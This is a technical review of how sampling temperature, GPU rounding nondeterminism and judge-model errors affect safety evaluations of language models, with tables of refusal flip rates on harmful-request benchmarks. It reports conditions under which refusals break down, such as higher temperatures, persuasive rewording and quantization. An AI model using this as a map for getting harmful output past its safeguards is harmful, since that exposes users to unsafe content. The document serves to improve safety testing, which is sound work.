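Miller works through a case in which each prompt's probability of failure, p, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at T=1.0. The between-prompt variance is 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At T=0, a prompt always fails if its p is above one half and never fails if it is below. The within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance triples to 1/4, so the total stays the same.

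The variance is harder to reduce at T=0, because repeating each prompt shrinks only the within-prompt part. With four runs per prompt at T=1.0, the total variance falls from 1/4 to 1/8. At T=0, every run of a prompt gives the same result, so the total stays at 1/4 however many times the tester repeats the prompts, and the tester can reduce it only by adding prompts.

A score of 0 or 1 with mean $\mu$ has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$ at any temperature, so lowering the temperature can reduce the total variance only if it also changes the mean. In Miller's second example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The mean score rises from 2/3 at T=1.0 to 3/4 at T=0, and the total variance falls from 0.22 to 0.19. If a correct answer counts as a safe response, greedy decoding cuts the measured failure rate from 33% to 25% without changing the model.

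For the test of 90 prompts at 0.05 and 10 at 0.60, the standard error of a single-shot score (its typical distance from the true mean) is about 3.1 percentage points at T=1.0 and 3.0 at T=0, if the tester drew the prompts from a larger set with the same mix. Running each prompt ten times lowers it to 1.8 points at T=1.0 but doesn't change it at T=0. T=1.0 therefore gives the more precise estimate when the tester can repeat runs.

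Measurements support this argument, at least for tests of ability. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, at T=0.2 and T=0.8. The total noise in the difference between two models' scores was similar at both temperatures, but most of it came from the choice of questions at T=0.2 and from sampling the answers at T=0.8. Wang used only tests scored for correctness, so it is unclear whether safety tests behave the same way.

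Miller's argument doesn't apply if the tester cares only about a fixed list of prompts. Wang points out that between-question noise is irrelevant in that case. A company checking whether a new version of its model still refuses 50 known attacks could use greedy decoding and, in theory, get a result with no noise. But that result would give little evidence about a product that samples at T=1.0.

Miller also offers a way to remove the within-prompt variance without changing the temperature. If the whole answer is a single token, the evaluator can read that token's probability instead of sampling it. For a one-token choice between refusing and complying, the formula would also convert that probability into the failure rate at every other temperature. However, most safety tests score long responses, and OpenAI's reasoning modes don't expose token probabilities.

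### When the product runs at another temperature

Miller's exception for studying a model at a chosen temperature covers any test meant to estimate how often a product's users will see a failure. T=1.0 has no special status in such a test, even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because users deal with the model and its temperature together. Veličković and colleagues point out that changing the temperature is equivalent to keeping T=1.0 and using a model with a different level of confidence.

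In the 100-prompt test, measuring at T=1.0 gives a failure rate of 10.5%, while users at T=0.7 would see 7.7%. The T=1.0 estimate is more than three times too high for the p=0.05 prompts and slightly too low for the p=0.60 prompts. If the product runs at T=1.3, which DeepSeek recommends for general conversation, users would see a failure rate of 14.2%, so testing at T=1.0 would hide failures.

Testing once at T=1.0 and converting the average failure rate to a lower temperature can give the wrong result. Applying the two-outcome formula to the mean of 10.5% gives 4.5% at T=0.7, well below the true 7.7%, because averaging first ignores that ten prompts have p=0.60. Converting each prompt separately would give the right answer here, but the tester would need a good estimate of p for every prompt, and real responses rarely depend on one token.

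With an open-weight model, a tester could instead sample at T=1.0 and weight each response by how much more or less likely it would have been at T=0.7. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* uses similar weights to move from temperature applied token by token to temperature applied to the whole response. These weights work best for short responses. Each weight is a product of per-token probability ratios, so over hundreds of tokens a few responses can end up with nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable. Rerunning the test at T=0.7 is usually simpler.

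Testing a low-temperature product at T=1.0 is still useful for finding its weak prompts. Testing at T=0 doesn't reveal that a prompt has p=0.05, while testing at T=1.0 still shows that a prompt with p=0.60 is a serious problem, even though it understates how often the greedy product would fail. Testing at T=1.0 is especially useful because small changes in wording can change p. In the two-outcome model, a prompt with p=0.45 never fails under greedy decoding, but if a user rephrases it and p rises to 0.55, it fails every time. Repeated runs of the original prompt at T=1.0 would have warned the tester by showing a failure rate of about 45%.

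## Variation that remains when the temperature is fixed

The same prompt at T=0 can produce different responses on different runs, although the formulas in the previous section treat greedy decoding as perfectly repeatable. A judge model can also give the same response different labels. Either effect can flip a prompt's label when the temperature hasn't changed. A tester who finds more flips at T=1.0 than at T=0 therefore needs to know how many would have happened without the change in temperature.

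### Rounding and near ties

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

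Each logit depends on a huge number of such additions. The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely, but they can. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A different order of additions could swap the two numbers, and greedy decoding would then choose "butter".

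Near ties between tokens matter much less at T=1.0 than at T=0. If the probability of "eggs" falls from 50.0% to 49.9%, about one sampled response in a thousand changes at T=1.0, but every response can change at T=0. A prompt on which "Sorry" and "Sure" are almost tied could therefore get a refusal on every greedy run one day and a harmful answer on every greedy run the next, even though its failure probability at T=1.0 barely changes.

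Rounding can still change individual sampled responses. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several GPUs and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A small shift in probability can change which token a given random number selects, so fixing the seed at T=1.0 doesn't guarantee the same text either.

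### Why the order of additions changes

Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU with the same data gives exactly the same result every time. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects a common explanation, that outputs vary mainly because a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order.

The order changes mainly because the load on the server changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch grows when the server is busy. To save time, the software uses different routines for different batch sizes. With few requests it may split a long sum between several processors and combine the partial sums, and with many requests it may leave each sum to one processor. These two ways of grouping the sum round differently. No information passes from one user's request to another's. Users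 can't see or control the load, so the variation looks random to them.

Many servers cut long prompts into chunks or reuse stored calculations for text they have already processed, and both practices can also regroup the sums. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of GPUs also affect greedy responses. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

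Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T=0. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the calculation routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence about the cause, but the test used only one prompt, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

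### How often answers change at T=0

Repeated runs can produce different text but the same label. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured variation in both the text and the labels. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and ran every combination ten times at T=0 with a fixed seed and no top-p truncation. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between a model's best and worst runs.

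The effect depended heavily on the task. At T=0 with examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions, although its wording was identical on only 46%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer every time on just 50% of questions, which safety tests would call a flip rate of 50%, and it never produced ten identical texts. Some of these flips may be extraction errors, since the program that extracted the answers relied on hard-coded rules.

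Longer responses were less stable, as one would expect if each token adds another chance of a near tie. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about what happened inside the commercial services. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic, which fits the batch explanation.

More recent work confirms the effect, though it is smaller for final answers. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always with greedy decoding.

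| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

The average score hardly changed even though individual answers flipped. One reason for the low flip rates is that these problems were easy for the models, and Atil and colleagues found that answers tend to be more stable where accuracy is higher. Another is that Xin and colleagues compared three runs instead of ten. An extra run can turn a stable prompt into a flipping one but can't make a flipping prompt stable, so flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

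Commercial models also vary at T=0. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, a 2026 study of code generation, Claude Opus 4.5 produced between 3 and 10 different files in 50 runs, depending on the layout of the prompt, and Mistral Medium produced between 42 and 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced between 6 and 21 on the same prompts, although it had been perfectly repeatable on the study's main prompts, so a tester can't assume that a model that is stable on one prompt will be stable on others. No batch size reliably prevents variation either. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a greedy response changed in a batch of 8 identical prompts but not in batches of 32 or 128, and later repeats didn't reproduce the pattern.

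Agents can vary so much at T=0 that a small increase in temperature does not visibly increase the variation. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents five times on each of 20 questions and counted the different sequences of actions. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 sequences at T=0, 2.1 at T=0.3 and 3.3 at T=0.7. Without the T=0 runs, a reader might have attributed the variation at T=0.3 to sampling.

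These studies measured ability, and there is less evidence on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) sets out a suitable design, which keeps decoding greedy and varies only the batch size, request timing and the other prompts in the batch. Any change in the text must then come from the server. Larsen found a flip rate of 7.8% at T=0, which suggests that refusals do vary, though he traced some of those flips to the judge.

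### The cost of identical outputs

Batch-invariant routines remove this variation but slow the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single request that required determinism cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%.

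Research systems have reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of the inference libraries vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, by keeping the fast routines but fixing the choice between them in advance. *BlockLock* (2026) instead holds the shape of the batch constant, which made two Qwen3 models 5.4% to 6.9% slower. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size and generated 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant routines in the same time.

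Existing deterministic modes may not always work. *Vosti* (2026) reports that vLLM's and SGLang's modes both still gave different logits when the server varied batch sizes, prompt chunking and the reuse of stored calculations. Xin and colleagues found no differences in either mode across about two dozen tests, which varied the other requests in the batch and the amount of stored text. Differences in software versions or exact test conditions may explain the disagreement.

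Identical outputs can also hide a near-tie from the tester. If two first words are almost equally likely, a deterministic server picks the same one every time, but a server with different GPUs may always pick the other. Joshi and colleagues argue for a weaker goal, distributional reproducibility, which requires each kind of outcome to appear as often as before when someone repeats the whole set of runs. This goal is more useful for estimating failure probabilities. Strict determinism is still valuable for debugging, because it lets a tester reproduce a failure exactly.

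### Judge noise

Judge errors could make labels flip even if the server returned the same text every time. Suppose a model refuses a prompt five times in identical words, and the judge mislabels each response independently with a probability of 2%. The chance that all five labels are correct is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so about 9.6% of such prompts would appear to flip. With ten responses per prompt, the figure would be 18.3%. With five responses, independent errors at a rate of 1.6% would produce a flip rate of 7.8%, the same as Larsen's average at T=0.

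Judges' errors are rarely independent, though. A judge that mislabels an unusual refusal once will probably mislabel it again. The table is for a hypothetical judge whose error rate still averages 2% but varies between prompts, following a beta distribution (a standard model for varying probabilities). The correlation measures how strongly an error on one label predicts an error on another label for the same prompt.

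| Correlation between errors | Prompts that appear to flip | Prompts mislabelled all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 6.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

Correlation reduces false flips but makes the remaining errors harder to detect. At a correlation of 0, a majority vote over the five labels removes nearly all errors. At a correlation of 1, voting removes none, and the judge looks perfectly reliable even though it mislabels 2% of prompts. The measured mean failure rate is 2% in every row, although the model never failed.

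Using several different judges helps only partly, because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models, which made them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges.

Correlated errors could also create a false temperature effect. At T=0, a prompt's five responses are often nearly identical, so the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. At T=1.0, the wording varies more, so the errors are probably less correlated. If the correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the apparent flip rate would rise from 4.1% to 6.8%, even if the model refused every time and the judge was just as accurate. The judge may also make more errors at T=1.0 if more responses are borderline or incoherent.

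The judge model also has a temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), summarizing earlier studies, reports that judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at T=0 and as little as 70% at T=1. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge at T=0 and got identical scores across three runs for 94% of items. Setting the judge to T=0 is therefore sensible where the API allows it, but the APIs for many newer closed models don't.

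A judge that scores more consistently isn't necessarily more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested judges on student essays, sampling at T=0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Yet the judges were about equally harsh at T=0 and T=0.7. Detecting this kind of bias requires comparing the scores with trusted labels, such as those from careful human reviewers.

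### Controls for a temperature comparison

To get a baseline flip rate, testers should repeat every prompt at T=0 as many times as at T=1.0, on the same hardware and under similar load. Spreading the runs over time is better than sending them all at once, since a quiet server may process them the same way each time. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) called commercial models five times on each of two days, and warns that five identical results only rule out a per-run chance of change above 45%. Ruling out a chance above about 6% would take 50 identical results. An average over hundreds of prompts needs fewer runs per prompt, but five runs are still too few to call any single prompt stable.

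Testers should also save responses from both temperatures and have the judge label each one several times. Because the text is identical each time, any flips come from the judge alone. Both temperatures are needed because the judge may be less consistent on one set than on the other. Suppose 3% of prompts flip when the judge relabels one saved response five times, 8% flip across five runs at T=0, and 20% flip across five runs at T=1.0. Temperature then accounts for roughly 12 of the 20 points, or somewhat less if the more varied wording at T=1.0 makes the judge's errors less correlated across runs.

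The report should give the temperature, top-p and top-k values that the API received, which may differ from those the tester intended. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) specified T=0.3 for all its models, but its software never sent the setting to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. Truncation settings can also have surprising effects. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Gemini 3 Pro took identical actions in more than 99% of runs at T=0.7 until the request also set top-p to 0.95. In theory, adding top-p should reduce variety, but on this service it made the temperature take effect.

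The length limit should be the same at both temperatures, and the report should state how many responses reached it. A limit can hide a failure by cutting off a response before the harmful part, or make an answer appear to have changed by cutting it off. In the medical-device study, 39 responses from two OpenAI models reached the limit without a readable answer, and the scoring counted each one as different in every field.

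## Experiments that vary temperature on harmful requests

Several research groups have sent the same harmful requests to the same models at different temperatures. In most of their experiments, models answered less consistently as the temperature rose, which supports the spread claim. The evidence for the rate claim is weaker, because average failure rates rose in some models, barely changed in others, and fell in Larsen's study.

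Larsen ran his 876 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using five seeds at each of the four temperatures, and collected 70,080 responses. He took 491 of the prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 385 from HarmBench. He sent them all without jailbreaks. For the comparison between models, Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response.

### Flips at each temperature

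The table gives the share of prompts whose label differed across the five seeds.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Every model flipped more at T=1.0 than at T=0, but over half of the average rise happened by T=0.3. Going from 0.7 to 1.0 added only 2.6 points, and Qwen 3 8B barely changed above 0.3. These results support sampling over greedy decoding more than they support choosing T=1.0 in particular.

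The flips at T=0.3 probably came from prompts on which the model was close to evenly split, because under the two-outcome formula, a prompt that fails 5% of the time at T=1.0 almost never fails at T=0.3. Five seeds are too few to measure rarer failures reliably, since a prompt that fails 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of failing at least once in five runs.

Larsen also measured stability as the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label. The average fell from 0.977 at T=0 to 0.942 at T=1.0, so the share of responses that departed from their prompt's most common label rose from 2.3% to 5.8%.

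This effect is statistically clear but small. Larsen used a Friedman test, which ranks the four temperatures by stability for each prompt and checks whether the rankings agree more than expected by chance. The rankings did agree more than chance (p < 0.001), but Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.038. One reason is that about three quarters of prompts kept the same label in all 20 runs, so the four temperatures tied on them. With five seeds per temperature, the test could detect an effect of temperature on only a minority of prompts.

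Full compliance moved the other way and was lowest at T=1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen's totals imply that about 6.2% of all responses complied, so the three lower temperatures must have averaged about 7%, more than twice the rate at T=1.0. The drop is surprisingly large, and another group should reproduce it before anyone relies on it.

### Copyright requests

Much of the instability came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts into 12 categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label.

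| Category | Prompts | Average stability | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

One copyright request drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers in 20 runs. Larsen suggests that models do not consistently classify reproducing such text as harmful or harmless. Prompts with plainly harmful words such as "bomb" drew slightly more stable responses than others.

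Copyright requests also seem to account for most of the compliance. The models complied with the 112 copyright prompts 45.9% of the time, which alone would produce a compliance rate of 5.9% across all 876 prompts. That matches the total rate Larsen reports in his detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B. If the category figures cover the same responses, almost every full answer in that analysis was to a copyright request. A change in the average compliance rate with temperature would then mean little for someone worried about weapons or hacking.

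The category figures are rough, though. The unstable prompts listed under copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to about 132, while the highest total Larsen reports for any model is about 125. Some prompts may have matched the keywords for more than one category.

The flip rate also depends on how partial answers are labeled. Over all 20 runs, it was 24.9% when partial answers had their own label, 17.8% when they counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Larsen gives the two-label figures only for all temperatures combined, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 7.8% to 19.4% came from changes between refusing and complying.

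### How much of the flipping is noise

On Larsen's server, greedy decoding often produced different text when the same prompt was repeated. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text on all five greedy runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The server processed prompts in batches with no settings to enforce determinism, so rounding probably caused most of the variation.

Larsen also used identical responses to measure the judge's noise. Among prompts whose five greedy responses were identical, the judge labeled the responses inconsistently for 1 of 643 prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T=0 were therefore judge errors. If the judge were equally inconsistent on Qwen 2.5's other prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips.

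The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made it less consistent. Judge noise could affect the comparison at every temperature but is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Llama 3.1 8B had very little measured judge noise and the largest rise in flips, from 5.1% to 23.6%. The check may understate judge noise, because responses that come out identical five times are often simple refusals that are easy to label.

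A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89.1% of them. For these two models, the flip rate over all 20 runs was 26.8% with Haiku's labels and 17.5% when Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed. He warns against treating the difference as a measure of judge noise, because dropping disputed responses also drops responses that really were borderline.

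The two judges differed more on the average compliance rate. Haiku classified 2,915 responses (8.3%) as fully compliant, while Llama 70B classified 1,955 (5.6%) of the same set that way. Changing the judge moved the rate by 2.7 percentage points, which is similar in size to many of the temperature effects researchers are trying to measure.

### What a single response can show

Larsen estimated how often the label from fewer runs matches the majority label from all five runs at the same temperature. He used Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 70B as the judge.

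| Temperature | One run per prompt | Three runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

He concludes that one run is enough at T=0 and recommends more at higher temperatures. This is reasonable advice for finding the usual response at a given temperature. It doesn't make one greedy run a good test of a product that samples at T=1.0, because the 98.7% figure compares greedy runs only with each other.

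Agreement with the majority is also a poor target for a tester looking for occasional failures. If a prompt gets four refusals and one harmful answer, the majority label is "refuse", and the run that produced the harmful answer counts as a mistake. Some of the lower agreement at T=1.0 is noise, but some of it may be the failures the tester is looking for.

Larsen also examined the 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model in which at least one of the 20 responses fully complied. For the median combination, a user would expect to need only two attempts to get a compliant answer. This figure excludes combinations that produced no compliant answer in 20 runs, even if they would produce one in 50, so it makes rare failures look easier to trigger than they are.

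### Why the average can stay flat while flips increase

A larger experiment also found that temperature affects instability and the average differently. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They also varied quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 responses.

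Prasad and Pal report that DFR, their measure of decision instability, reached 53.0% at T=1.0, while average attack success often changed only modestly. The 53.0% is a peak among vulnerable models, so it shouldn't be compared with Larsen's 19.4%, which is an average across four models. Differences in the number of runs or in the labels could also make the two figures incomparable.

The average can stay flat while the flip rate rises, because flips go in both directions. At T=1.0, the model sometimes answers some prompts it always refused at T=0 and sometimes refuses others it always answered.

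With two labels and $n$ independent runs, a prompt with failure probability $p$ flips with probability

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

The first subtracted term is the chance that every run fails, and the second is the chance that none does. With five runs, a prompt that fails either 5% or 95% of the time has a 22.6% chance of flipping, and one that fails half the time has a 93.8% chance.

In the first section's example, the mean failure rate is 5% at both temperatures. At T=0, five prompts out of 100 always fail. At T=1.0, those five fail half the time and 25 others fail one time in ten. The expected flip rate over five runs therefore rises from zero to about 15%.

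A high flip rate doesn't require a high failure rate. If every prompt failed 14% of the time, about 53% of them would flip over five runs. With ten runs, a failure probability of about 7% would produce a similar flip rate. Prasad and Pal's peak is therefore compatible with a model that refuses most of the time.

Changes in individual responses can also cancel out in the overall score when temperature isn't involved. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared 50 quantized models with the originals on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Quantization switched up to 21% of responses between biased and unbiased, even though the overall bias score stayed the same. Responses the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Temperature probably affects the same uncertain responses, though they didn't test that.

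Prasad and Pal found little sign that quantization and temperature worsen each other's effects. Storing the weights in 4 bits left attack success unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at baseline, whose attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. They recommend reporting stability over several samples for any safety claim about a high temperature. Their results support this recommendation whatever the exact size of the effect.

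### Studies that found little or mixed effect

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested 56 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. They took one response per request, mostly at T=0.7, and cautioned that fixed decoding settings might miss part of a model's safety behaviour.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that earlier work had found the choice between greedy decoding and sampling to matter less than the system prompt, the prompt template or the wording, but said more research was needed. The finding is plausible for average scores. In Xie and colleagues' tests, rewording requests persuasively raised the share that GPT-4o fulfilled from 30% to as much as 95%, far more than any average effect of temperature described here. But average scores can't rule out changes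 on individual prompts, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

For their own comparison, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary sets of instructions with no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested the saved models on the SORRY-Bench requests at T=0 and T=0.7.

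The average share of unsafe requests fulfilled was always higher at T=0.7 for the Llama-based models, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. The Llama result was uncertain because the ranges across the five training seeds overlapped heavily, so a researcher who trained only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

Results varied a great deal with the training seed. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data for the same time fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests at T=0.7. The two-outcome formula predicts that raising the temperature reduces failures on prompts that fail more than half the time. An average this high is still consistent with the formula if most failing prompts failed almost every time. A higher temperature would have reduced failures on those prompts only slightly, while other prompts could begin to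 fail occasionally.

The sampling settings may have hidden some rare failures. Fraser and colleagues used min-p truncation at 0.1, which removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In the three-token example from the first section, this setting removes "Sure", so the model always refuses. Their comparison could detect failures on prompts where the model was fairly evenly split between refusing and complying, but would have missed many rarer failures that start at the first word.

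*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that temperature had even less effect. The study compressed the stored calculations that a model reuses for earlier text, then counted how often this turned refusals into other responses. The main results used greedy decoding, but as a check, the study reran 520 AdvBench requests on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at T=0.6, with top-p 0.9 and three seeds.

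The 12 sampled results ranged from 4.66 percentage points below their greedy counterparts, for Gemma-2-9B, to 0.31 points above, for Mistral-7B. The study concludes that greedy decoding gives a tight estimate of the flip rate caused by compression.

That conclusion holds for severe damage but not for rare failures. When compression makes a model answer nearly every harmful request, a modest change in temperature can reveal few additional failures. Top-p at 0.9 also removes every other first word when "Sorry" has more than 90% of the probability, so T=0.6 with this setting is close to greedy decoding on prompts that the model usually refuses. The check also didn't include temperatures near T=1.0.

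### Do incoherent responses look safe?

Larsen suspects that incoherence lowered compliance at T=1.0, but this is hard to check from his results. He didn't count incoherent responses separately, and the judge had to label each one a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

Other benchmarks treat nonsense as safe. Xie and colleagues count a response as a refusal unless it contains content that helps with the unsafe request. When they encoded requests in ciphers, most models failed to understand them and produced nonsense, so their safety scores improved. A model that produces nonsense at a high temperature would also look safer under this rule. Broadwater's main measure, by contrast, counts incoherence as a failure, so the same garbled response could have opposite effects on a model's score in the two studies.

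Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, ran seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. They used greedy decoding to find the prompts each model refused, then sampled ten responses per prompt at T=1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They separated incoherence from refusal by sorting responses to the greedily refused prompts into coherent refusals, coherent non-refusals, and degenerate or unclassifiable text.

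Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal, and an automatic detector looked for degenerate output by measuring repetition and how improbable the text was to a small language model. Three of the researchers labelled 50 responses by hand. The judges matched the human majority on 45 of them and labelled the other five as refusals when most of the humans did not. The automatic labels may therefore slightly understate how often models stopped refusing.

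The table shows the share of greedily refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

| Model | T=1.0 | T=1.5 | T=2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
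| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

This is good evidence for the spread claim. Greedy decoding gave a refusal on all of these prompts, while sampling at T=1.0 produced coherent alternatives on 3% to 17% of them. Incoherence can't explain the result, because degenerate responses don't count. The percentages keep rising above T=1.0, so a tester who only wants to find weak prompts might find more at T=1.5, if they can keep the output coherent.

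A coherent non-refusal isn't always harmful. Only 100 of the 200 JailbreakBench prompts in the test were harmful, but under greedy decoding every model refused between 103 and 128 of the 200. Each model therefore refused at least three harmless prompts, and answering those would be an improvement.

The table also can't show whether the rate claim is true, because it covers only prompts that each model refused at T=0. Raising the temperature can only reduce refusals in that group. A fair count would also include harmful requests that the model answered at T=0 but sometimes refused at a higher temperature.

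Another result from Howard and colleagues comes closer to measuring the average. They built a method that first generates a few tokens greedily. If the text opens like a known refusal and continues as one, the method returns the complete greedy refusal. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and samples a new response. Of the prompts the model refused under greedy decoding, it still refused 91.9% at T=2.0 without this method and 98.3% with it.

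For Llama-3.1-8B at T=1.0, though, the method hardly changed the share of prompts that the model handled correctly, by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The difference from ordinary sampling was at most 0.15 percentage points on each of three prompt sets, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 points at T=2.0. The refusals lost at T=1.0 made almost no difference to the model's average, even though ten samples included coherent non-refusals on 3.2% of the prompts.

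Refusals depend heavily on the first few words, which helps explain why this method works. Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 greedy refusals on harmful JailbreakBench prompts with "I'm sorry, but I". At T=2.0, 43% of samples diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched a known refusal opening. Most were still refusals, worded differently, so the first token often influences the outcome but doesn't determine it.

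Howard and colleagues' data also limit how much incoherence could explain at T=1.0. For five of the seven models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-E2B and Llama-3.1-8B), between 94% and almost 100% of greedy refusals on each prompt set remained coherent refusals at that temperature, so at most about 6% of those models' responses to these prompts were incoherent.

Incoherence would have to be much more common to explain Larsen's result by itself. To cut compliance from about 7% to 3.0%, nonsense would have to replace well over half of the compliant responses. Larsen's responses could run to 512 tokens, while Howard and colleagues stopped at 128, so his had more chance to become incoherent. If a response had a 6% chance of breaking down in each 128 tokens, about 22% of responses would break down within 512.

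The comparison is imperfect because Larsen used no truncation, while Howard and colleagues mostly used each model's recommended truncation settings. Truncation removes unlikely tokens, so Larsen's responses may have been incoherent more often. Still, incoherence probably explains only part of the fall.

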